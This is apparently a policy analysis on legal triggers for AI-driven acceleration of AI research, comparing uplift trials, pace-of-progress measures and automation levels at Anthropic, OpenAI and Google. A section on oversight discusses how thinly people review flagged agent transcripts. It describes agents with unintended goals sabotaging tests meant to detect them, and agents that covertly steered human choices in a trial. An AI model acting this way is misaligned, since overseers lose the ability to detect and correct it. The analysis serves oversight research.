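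Surveys can be more trustworthy if the regulator runs them. It could choose the wording, draw the sample at random from the payroll and promise employees that their managers will not see individual answers. Asking the same questions every quarter would at least make the results comparable over time. The answers would still be opinions, and METR's first trial showed that developers can honestly misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

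Only the fixed-task trial produces an uplift figure that a regulator could reproduce without trusting the company's account. The regulator would need access to the newest internal model, a preserved copy of the reference model, and a set of tasks kept secret so that the company cannot train on them. It should also hire its own engineers. The company's employees know their tools better, but they could lower the measured uplift by working slowly with the new model, and this would be hard to prove.

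The trial would have to be larger than a small pilot but need not be very expensive. Suppose engineers' completion times typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, and the true speed-up is 1.8. The regulator would need roughly 60 people for each model to be confident that the speed-up is above 1.5. Testing two models with 120 people, at eight hours each and $150 an hour, would cost about $144,000, excluding computing costs. That covers one task, and a credible trigger would need several.

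A drafter who wants an uplift trigger that outsiders can verify should therefore define it by such a trial, and specify the reference model, the required speed-up and how to combine results across tasks. The trial would measure coding uplift among outside engineers, who lack the company's internal tools and experience. Estimating the effect on the company's own researchers would still require assumptions about how much of their time they spend coding and how much the extra code is worth.

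## Which measure best matched the pace of AI development in 2026?

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published evidence of how fast they were improving their models and how much AI was helping. Someone drafting a trigger can use this evidence to check which kind would have fired when the pace changed. Anthropic is the most important case because it is the only one of the three where outside evaluators found a large acceleration.

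### A report that looked for automation

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. This is an argument about replacement, since Anthropic treated the danger as distant while the model could not do the researchers' work.

METR reviewed the argument in May and found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could add to the danger by substantially accelerating AI R&D before fully automating it. METR also thought Anthropic's staff survey was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected its conclusion.

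METR accepted the conclusion anyway, mostly because of other evidence about replacement. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. Anthropic monitored itself for signs of acceleration, but METR noted that the company had not made this evidence public. So in spring 2026, outsiders could check fairly well whether AI had replaced Anthropic's researchers, but not whether it was speeding them up.

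Anthropic's own statements then changed quickly. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). thezvi noted that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. METR, which had read both the public and a private version of the August report, concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

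### How METR arrived at a doubling

For its November assessment, METR used benchmark scores from models that Anthropic had not released, records of training and computing power, counts of code, and about 15 interviews with key staff. For its main measurement, METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025 on the company's own version of Epoch's capabilities index. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that range, a year of progress after October 2025 would have taken between eighteen months and nearly three years at the earlier pace.

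METR's overall judgement was a little less precise. Most of the staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They disagreed somewhat among themselves, and they had initially thought a large acceleration was unlikely. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and much of AI progress depends on computing power, so doubling the pace would normally require a remarkable increase in something else.

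The Indian Express reported that METR had data on three unreleased models, whose training runs finished between July and October. Infobae reported that including new models accounts for the rise from the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card to 1.9. thezvi argued that, with public models alone, someone could still claim that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at the old rate.

A government that relied on public benchmarks would therefore have had weaker evidence, and had it later. It would also need a consistent rule for dating models. If it dated old models by their release and new ones by the end of training, which might be three months before release, the recent part of the line would look too steep even if the company had not sped up.

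METR gave several reasons why its doubling figure could be wrong, according to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The figure could be an underestimate because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index had at times understated the growth in real-world impact. It could also be an overestimate because the index favours checkable tasks and Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow.

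A slow start could make Anthropic's later speedup look much larger. Suppose similar companies normally gain 12 points a year, but Anthropic gained only 10 a year in the earlier period and 19 a year since. Its pace would be 1.9 times its own earlier rate but only 1.6 times the normal one.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

A faster pace does not show that AI caused the speedup, because companies were also buying more chips and hiring more people, and either could have produced it on its own.

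METR, which had Anthropic's records of training compute, was confident that training compute did not explain why scores began to rise faster. Anthropic's computing power had also been growing before October 2025, so the earlier rate of progress already included the effect of that growth. Training compute could explain the faster rise only if it had started growing faster too.

The other causes are harder to rule out. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* mentions hiring as one of them. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI's contribution had grown since. By October 2026, its researchers subjectively estimated that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, though they did not all agree.

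If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8 if the causes add, or 1.7 if they multiply. In the version of Greenblatt's formula that includes larger training runs, a speed-up of 1.75 corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 4. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would correspond to an uplift of 2 to 12 if AI had caused all of the acceleration. Even a direct estimate of the pace of progress therefore gives only a rough idea of how much AI is helping each researcher.

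Some critics think METR gave AI too much credit. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that is behind can copy proven methods, which is quicker than inventing them. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much came from AI.

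Imas and Garicano's finding is compatible with METR's if the money was spent on staff, data and experiments instead of larger training runs. Catching up is a good explanation for 2025, but it should no longer apply once a company draws level. If it were the main cause, Anthropic's scores should soon rise more slowly. METR saw signs that some growth rates were still increasing, which is evidence against this explanation, but those signs come from only a few months of data.

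In choosing between triggers, the way AI contributed matters as much as the amount. At Anthropic, AI contributed mainly as an assistant. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that METR had concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A replacement trigger covering that work would therefore not have gone off. METR did see some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

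### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. According to Xataka, Anthropic removed METR's estimates of how much training had sped up, the breakdown of progress by computing power, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

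Readers would need these parts to check the 80% figure. Without the division between computing power, data and algorithms, outsiders can't tell how much progress came from better ideas or better data, or whether AI helped to produce them. METR kept the right to publish its conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

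METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although KSL notes that AI companies give it free access to models. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping competitors go faster would increase the risks.

This is a reasonable argument against full publication, but not against showing the evidence to a government in confidence. Thezvi urged Congress to subpoena the full report. Even with it, officials might not be able to settle the question, since, according to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

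### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the November assessment and Anthropic's current policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Anthropic had not said so. Naam describes Anthropic as expecting to soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress.

If the trigger is a doubling of pace, Anthropic has reached it when measured by total pace, which METR judges to be about twice that of 2024 and 2025. If only the acceleration caused by AI counts, the figure is 1.7 or 1.8, and Anthropic falls just short.

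The company's August statement suggests also comparing the present pace with what it would be without AI. AI was already giving some help in 2024 and 2025. If it made progress 15% faster then, and has multiplied the pace by another 1.75 since, the total speedup is almost exactly a factor of 2. METR's uncertainty is far larger than the differences between these answers, so both sides can accept its evidence and still disagree.

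McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish an analysis within weeks, including how it compared with the policy's standard. Whatever the company concludes, it will be interpreting "dramatically" after seeing the data. A law could avoid this by setting the factor of acceleration and the baseline in advance, and by specifying whether to count all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI.

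### Google's finding of no overall acceleration

Google reached a very different result. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" inside the company and found that some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. According to thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, this assessment is new to Google's safety reports.

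Google's phrase "end-to-end" refers to the whole process, from an idea to a better model. By Amdahl's law, coding could have become much faster without significantly speeding up that process.

Neither kind of trigger should have gone off at Google if it was meant to warn of a large change of pace. Google is therefore a poor test of which kind is better, because no trigger with a high enough threshold would have gone off. A trigger based on the automation of components could have given a false alarm.

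Google's result is compatible with METR's. Thezvi saw Argon as a substantial advance for Google but still preferred the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google's researchers mainly use Google's models, they may have had less help from AI. Google also judged its own acceleration, by its own standard for "significant", while METR judged another organisation.

### Much more agent work at OpenAI

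At OpenAI, the use of agents grew far more than the pace of progress. By the company's November report, described in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agents' daily working time per researcher had grown about elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. Code per active contributor had already risen to several times its pre-2025 level, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, and experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August.

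Frontier models gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, about 17% more than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points double the 80% time horizon, so the horizon would double every 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate and every 4.3 months at Epoch's.

Even this modest difference may not be an acceleration. OpenAI cautioned that its models score higher on its own version of the index than on the original. A constant gap between the two versions would not affect the yearly increase, but a gap that widened by 2.4 points a year would account for the entire difference. The two estimates also cover different periods. METR compared Anthropic's recent growth with its earlier growth on the same index. Until OpenAI publishes the same comparison for its own models, no one can say how much its progress has sped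 up.

Another OpenAI measure changed much more. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for how well its models predict the next piece of text in material they have not seen. Lower scores are better, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and was hardly better, but that scores then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2.

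This score measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models became far more capable through later stages of training. A government that used the score to track progress would have seen almost none for nearly three years and then a sudden burst. The scores also depend on the test material and on how a model divides up text, so they are hard to compare between companies. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement.

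OpenAI's explanation for the burst also differs from METR's for Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits the burst mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. These causes are hard to separate. If a researcher had an idea in 2024 and agents helped her make it work in 2026, the improvement could count as long-term research or as automation.

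OpenAI's staff still saw people as the main source of ideas. Safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though models helped to carry them out. Some pretraining specialists had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Agents were far from replacing people, but they were no longer only writing code.

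### Did uplift move first?

| Company | Pace of progress | Sign of uplift | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Index rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | About eight times the old amount of code per person | Cannot yet make the most important contributions to training |
| OpenAI | Index rising 16.4 points a year, against Epoch's 14 for the frontier | Several times the old amount of code per contributor | 46% success on tasks of two to four hours |
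| Google | No significant end-to-end acceleration, by its own assessment | Some components of R&D becoming automated | 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes, by Naam's estimate |

At Anthropic, uplift clearly came before full replacement. This is true almost by definition, since a useful assistant will normally raise people's output well before it can do their jobs. An uplift trigger set at 1.2 would be met before any replacement trigger, but it would be worthless as a warning. It matters more that the pace of progress also rose before full replacement, by enough to concern a government.

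Uplift can also give a rough prediction of the pace. Kwa's figure of about 2.8 for researcher uplift at Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 implied overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's later system cards gave figures of 1.5 or more and about 1.7, and METR's figures imply that AI's contribution had reached 1.7 or 1.8 by October. The prediction was roughly right, though somewhat low.

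If OpenAI's "several-fold" means four times as much code, the same method gives a researcher uplift of 2 and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast, compared with an index growing at most 17% faster than Epoch's estimate for the frontier. Both predictions are close enough to be encouraging, but the exponents are guesses, the baselines don't match, and "several-fold" may not mean fourfold.

No replacement threshold could have produced such a prediction, because it would have remained unmet throughout. A gradual measure of autonomy is a fairer comparison. At OpenAI, agents' unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, so autonomy was rising too. OpenAI also had longer real-task horizons than Google, by Naam's estimates, and there was some sign that it was progressing faster. This fits the view that autonomy is the better measure.

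Anthropic has not published task records as detailed as OpenAI's, so the same comparison isn't possible there. If its agents' success rates had also climbed steeply since October 2025, a trigger based on those rates might have given as good a warning as one based on uplift. The evidence from 2026 counts strongly against waiting for full replacement, but much less against measuring agents' progress towards it.

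### The share of code that AI writes

Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes, which is easy to understand but is a poor measure of pace. In August, AI was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged, yet the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast.

Suppose a team used to write 100 lines of code a day by hand. If it still produces 100 lines a day and AI writes 75 of them, AI's share is 75% and output has not changed. If people still write 100 lines and AI adds 300, AI's share is also 75%, but output has quadrupled.

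AI's share of code also stops being informative as it approaches 100%. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, so its share could not have doubled by the second quarter of 2026, while the amount of code per person more than tripled.

This measure shows who typed the code, but an engineer may have specified and checked every line. A government could still use it as a sign that people understand less of their own code, but would need the total amount of code and some measure of its value before drawing conclusions about speed. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* pointed out that OpenAI's counts of research activity have a similar weakness.

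### Three companies that chose what to publish

Three companies are too few to show which measure works best in general. If a worthless measure had an even chance of matching the pace at each company, it would match at all three one time in eight. The companies are also not independent of one another. They compete for the same staff, use one another's published methods and released their best models in the same few months, so something that affected all three could easily look like evidence for one measure.

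The companies also decided what outsiders would see. Anthropic invited METR in and then removed much of the evidence, while Google and OpenAI assessed themselves. Their incentives are mixed because rapid progress may attract both investors and regulators. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment. The comparison would also omit any company that found a large acceleration and chose not to disclose it.

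The most useful evidence would come from a company where agents did far more work alone while people's overall output barely rose, or the reverse, but no such case is available. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the two seem to have risen together, so it is hard to tell which one the pace of development followed. In its November report, OpenAI proposed requiring AI labs to track and publish indicators of AI speeding up its own development. To separate the two measures, such a rule would have to require every company to report its own index scores from before and after AI became widely used, success rates for agents working alone, and results from the same uplift trial.

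## What changes when no human is needed at all?

No company has yet claimed to have replaced its researchers, so the best argument for a replacement trigger is based on what would happen if a company did replace them. Removing the last person from the work could change how research grows, and could leave no one who might notice a problem.

### A workforce limited by chips

As long as agents need supervision, the number a company can use depends on its staff. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers who can each supervise ten agents. It can then use at most 10,000 agents, even if it buys more chips. If each researcher can supervise a hundred, the limit is 100,000. If agents need no supervision, the company can run as many as its chips allow.

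The number of AI copies available to do the work could be very large. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. It estimated that the chips needed to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and many millions within a few years. The first agents able to do everything might be inefficient. If they needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But Forethought estimates that better software halves the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability about every six months.

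Human attention already seems scarce. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, the same sessions could do five times as much work, if the company had enough chips to run them.

However, chips can become the limit on the number of agents while those agents still need human supervision. A company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 50,000 agents reaches its hardware limit once each researcher can supervise 50 agents. From then on, the company can run more agents by adding chips, provided that the supervision each agent needs keeps falling. A trigger that required agents to need no supervision would not fire at this point.

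### Would the loop speed up or die out?

When chips limit the number of agents, better software has the same effect as more chips, because it lets each chip run more agents. Those agents can then improve the software further. Forethought asks what would happen to this loop if the company bought no more chips.

In its example, a company starts with one agent that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the company's software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two agents. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two agents need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four agents need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. If the second doubling instead takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, the agents need a month and a half for the second and just over a month for the third, so progress keeps speeding up. Progress speeds up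 when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down when it takes more.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, express this condition as a single number:

r = λ × α / β

Here β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The exponent α measures how much research depends on labour rather than computing power for experiments, and λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way when they work in parallel. The numerator is therefore the return to extra research labour, and the denominator is the rising difficulty. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

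Suppose λ is 0.6 and α is 0.5, so that doubling the number of agents makes discoveries come only 1.23 times as fast. If β is 0.25, r is 1.2 and each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the last. If β is 0.5, r is 0.6 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

The difference is much larger when r is far from 1. Forethought worked through two cases in which the first doubling takes a month, ignoring any interference between agents:

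| Doubling of software | Slowing down (r = 0.7) | Speeding up (r = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |
| All five | 300 days | about 73 days |

Nobody knows r with much precision. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and think there is about a 60% chance that progress would speed up. They expect full automation to make software progress about eight times (range 2 to 32) as fast as in 2020–2024 before the loop has any effect. They think it about 60% likely that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than a year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years would. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

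All of this assumes that AI can do every part of AI research. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They also assume that nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe.

### Dividing by almost nothing

Uplift rises steeply as human time approaches zero. An engineer who spends two hours on the 80-hour interpreter has an uplift of 40. If she spends 12 minutes, it is 400. Saving another six minutes doubles it to 800. If the agent needs no help, uplift is undefined because the calculation divides by zero.

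Small timing errors also start to matter a great deal. An examiner who recorded 12 minutes, but could be off by ten either way, would know only that the uplift was between about 220 and 2,400. Output per researcher has a similar problem. A company that cut its research staff from 1,000 to ten and produced the same amount would have a hundred times the output per person, but its models would improve no faster.

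The other side of the ratio can also become too large to mean much. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, which generated 130 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. One person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to finish them. Dividing the token count by the hours people worked would give a huge number, but we could not tell from it who chose the approach or checked the result.

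This is a bigger problem for tracking uplift over time than for a trigger. A trigger set at 3 would go off long before human input got close to zero, and whether the figure later reached 400 or 800 would not matter. It would matter if a law set further obligations at very high levels of uplift. For those, overall speed-up is a better measure, because it compares rates of progress and does not divide by human effort.

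### Who would notice a problem?

While a company still needs people to do research, some of them may notice if something goes wrong. Once AI could fully replace them, the company would employ them only if it chose to or the law required it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI, and that monitoring would matter much more if models could build their own successors.

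Pistillo and colleagues call the transfer of AI research to agents "handoff" and divide it into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions. Handoff is complete when agents develop their successors without human direction, execution, review or authorisation. The danger is that an agent with goals its developers did not intend could influence the training of the next model and sabotage the tests meant to detect such goals. The next model might then have similar goals and be better at pursuing them.

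People already review very little of what agents do. OpenAI's reports imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions go to a person for review, or at most one in 10,000. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate the weekly total at 50 million to 100 million. On that estimate, people review about one transcript in every one to two million.

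These figures cover dedicated safety review, not engineers reading an agent's code before merging it, so people may have more chances to notice a problem than the percentages suggest. A low review rate might also be acceptable if the monitors caught everything important. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a thorough test of its human reviewers, so outsiders can't tell how well people would catch what the monitors missed.

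An incident at OpenAI in September shows how people can help. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A larger incident could overwhelm the reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, the review would take almost two years, although they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

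Keeping people in charge of approvals may not be enough either. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour. The people working with those agents chose that option 86% of the time.

One weakness of this argument for a replacement trigger is that companies can lose oversight well before agents replace everyone. People at the leading companies still set the overall direction of research and make the main decisions about releasing models, but agents already do most of the review. Toner and colleagues describe an employee of a frontier company who used AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made himself. He would also have struggled to check them all closely.

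Conversely, a company whose agents could do all the research might keep a large staff to watch them. A test of whether agents can code alone would not show who was checking their work, so a government worried that nobody would notice a problem should measure review directly, as Apollo proposes.

### If people still choose the experiments

A coding trigger covers only part of the research that Forethought's loop requires. A small study cited by Toner and colleagues divided AI researchers' work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Of these, Toner and colleagues class only running experiments and analysing results as mostly engineering. Agents could write all the code while people still decided what to test and why.

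The loop could still speed up with people in it, but it would need a higher r. Suppose agents can do a share b of the research labour, people do the rest, and the two combine as in the Cobb-Douglas formula. Better software then increases only the agents' share, and the condition for progress to speed up becomes:

b × r > 1

With Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2, agents would have to do more than 83% of the labour. If agents did only the coding, and coding was half of the labour, r would have to be above 2. But if r were 3.6, the top of their range, a share of 28% would be enough.

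Full replacement matters most if r is only slightly above 1. If r is much higher, progress could start to speed itself up while people still do much of the research, and if r is below 1, even full replacement would not be enough. This assumes that agents' work can partly make up for a shortage of human work. If it can't, as in Amdahl's law, people would remain a bottleneck until agents could do everything, which would strongly favor a replacement trigger.

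Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also finds that progress could start to feed on itself with people still involved. His condition is that this number exceeds 1:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and training to reach the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose a is 0.20 and σ is 0.15. If 80% of the gain survives, R is 1.07 and small improvements build on one another, but if only 70% survives, R is 0.93 and their effects fade.

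Slow human checks could therefore be keeping R below 1, and removing them could push it above 1. But removing them could also lower χ if the agents' unchecked work turned out to be wrong. Burtsev notes that χ can be high with many people involved, as long as they evaluate and use the agents' work efficiently. R can pass 1 at any level of AI ability. The acceleration may at first be too small to see, and fast progress doesn't prove that R is above 1.

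Burtsev also shows that looking at one company at a time could mislead. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but their combined R is 1.1. A replacement trigger applied to each company separately would miss this, and an uplift trigger might too. These are mathematical results, and Burtsev has not measured R at any real company.

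### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Even if agents could do all the research, they would still need chips for experiments. Forethought estimated r at about 1 to 4, then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 to account for a fixed supply of chips. It did not lower the range further because better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power.

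Training a new model can also take months, however quickly agents come up with ideas. Forethought suggests that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to about three weeks and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an acceleration more than prevent it.

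*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to estimate the present strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much research effort increases with better AI, and how much AI improves with better algorithms. If the product is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without extra staff or chips. The paper estimates the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring AI's ability on Epoch's capabilities index. For the product to exceed 1, the second must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

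To see how close AI was to this, the economists compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If AI had since made them four times as productive, as in Anthropic's staff survey, each point would have added about 9% to their productivity. The economists thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high. That figure also covers only human work, so with Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, the gain in research would be closer to 5% a point.

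They concluded that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but appeared to be strengthening. An average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

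The paper also explains why automating research might produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose two parts of training use the same amount of computing power, and agents reduce one of them to almost nothing. The total falls by about half, but it can't fall much further until someone improves the other part. Agents are likely to be best at improvements that a computer can check, which include much of coding. A trigger for fully automated coding might therefore go off at the start of a burst that soon ends.

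### How late would the warning come?

A trigger that waits for full replacement could leave very little time to act. In Forethought's faster example, software quality doubles five times in about ten weeks. METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out after a sixteen-week delay. If a government learned of full automation that late, software would already be more than 32 times as good. In the slower example, it would have doubled twice and be most of the way to a third doubling.

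Much could also happen before agents replaced the last researcher. Suppose AI progress ran at twice its old pace for a year, then at four times its old pace for another year before full replacement. A replacement trigger would go off after six years' worth of progress had happened in two. A trigger set at a doubling of the pace could have gone off two years earlier, minus the time needed to detect the doubling.

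Forethought's analysis provides much of the case for treating full automation as a turning point, but it recommends acting earlier. It suggests that companies commit not to exceed a set pace of software progress, for example five times the recent rate, without specific protections. To predict when they will reach that pace, they would track the pace of progress, test what agents can do alone and extrapolate from their employees' productivity gains. Forethought wants these preparations in place early because, once there are clear signs of runaway progress, it may be too late to make the necessary changes.

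## How do teams of people and agents blur the distinction?

At the leading AI companies, people and agents now share most of the engineering. A person describes what she wants, agents write and test the code, and she corrects or approves the result. Such a team can fail a strict replacement test and still do very well on an uplift test. Researchers have started to grade the work that falls between the two.

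### Six levels of automation

In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho split AI research and engineering into more than sixty tasks. Their model was O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations task by task, but in terms too broad to be of much use for AI research. They graded each task from 0 to 5 according to how far they thought current AI automates it. Anthropic has adopted the scale, on which the grades are called automation levels, AL0 to AL5:

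| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Looks things up, suggests ideas, polishes text | The same work as before |
| AL2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
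| AL5, "autonomous" | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

A strict replacement trigger is met only at AL5, but uplift can begin at AL2 and become very large at AL4, with a person still involved in every task.

Epoch's definition of AL5 allows "little or no human involvement". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a stricter standard at Anthropic, where AI at AL5 would find a problem, decide what work was needed, and develop, test and deploy a solution without any human involvement. A task that needed a two-minute sign-off could therefore be AL5 for Epoch but AL4 for Anthropic, and lawmakers who used the scale would have to choose between the two definitions.

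Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applied the scale to the company's own R&D. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then studied how people and AI did this work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

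In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and nothing Anthropic measured was at AL5. A trigger that required AL5 would not have fired in either month, even though Anthropic's engineers had greatly changed how they worked in between.

These shares don't convert neatly into uplift. As a rough illustration, we can treat them as shares of the time the work would take by hand. Suppose AL4 work still takes people a tenth of that time, and the 9% or so of work below AL3 takes all of it. The overall uplift is then about 1.6 if AL3 work takes 80% of its old time, and about 3.6 if it takes 25%. The result depends mostly on AL3 work, which is nearly two thirds of Anthropic's work and isn't counted in the headline figure of 26%.

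The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how sudden the change was. Once agents can join their own pieces of code together, hundreds of tasks could move from AL3 to AL4 at once, even if each engineer saves only a few minutes. And if Anthropic graded February's work using July's list of tasks, it missed any tasks that people had stopped doing by July.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Even an unbiased grader would overestimate AI's share from the records, because agents log every step they take, while an engineer who works out a design on her way home may leave only a two-line message. A regulator could ask independent engineers to interview staff and regrade a random sample of tasks. With 200 tasks, the margin of error would be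 about six percentage points, small enough to tell 26% from 15%.

An agent that "leads" at AL4 doesn't necessarily make the important decisions, because a person still approves its output. Pistillo and colleagues take the 26% to mean that Anthropic is increasingly handing important decisions, such as safety assessments, to agents. The 26% doesn't show this, and they say themselves that people keep control of the consequential decisions. They have better evidence in an Anthropic project where agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the direction.

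### What an agent workday measures

OpenAI's measure is the time its agents spend running, which in October came to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

Pistillo and colleagues give the figure per workday of human labour, as OpenAI did with its earlier figure of 3.1, but Infobae gives it per calendar day. If Infobae is right and researchers work five days a week, the figure is equivalent to about 8 per workday, and agent time grew about 2.6-fold between mid-August and October, rather than 1.8-fold.

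eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that these workdays add up the time of agents running in parallel, so 3.1 of them doesn't mean that one agent did three days of human research in a day. A slow agent also logs more hours than a fast one for the same result. If OpenAI doubled its agents' speed and gave them no extra work, the count would halve.

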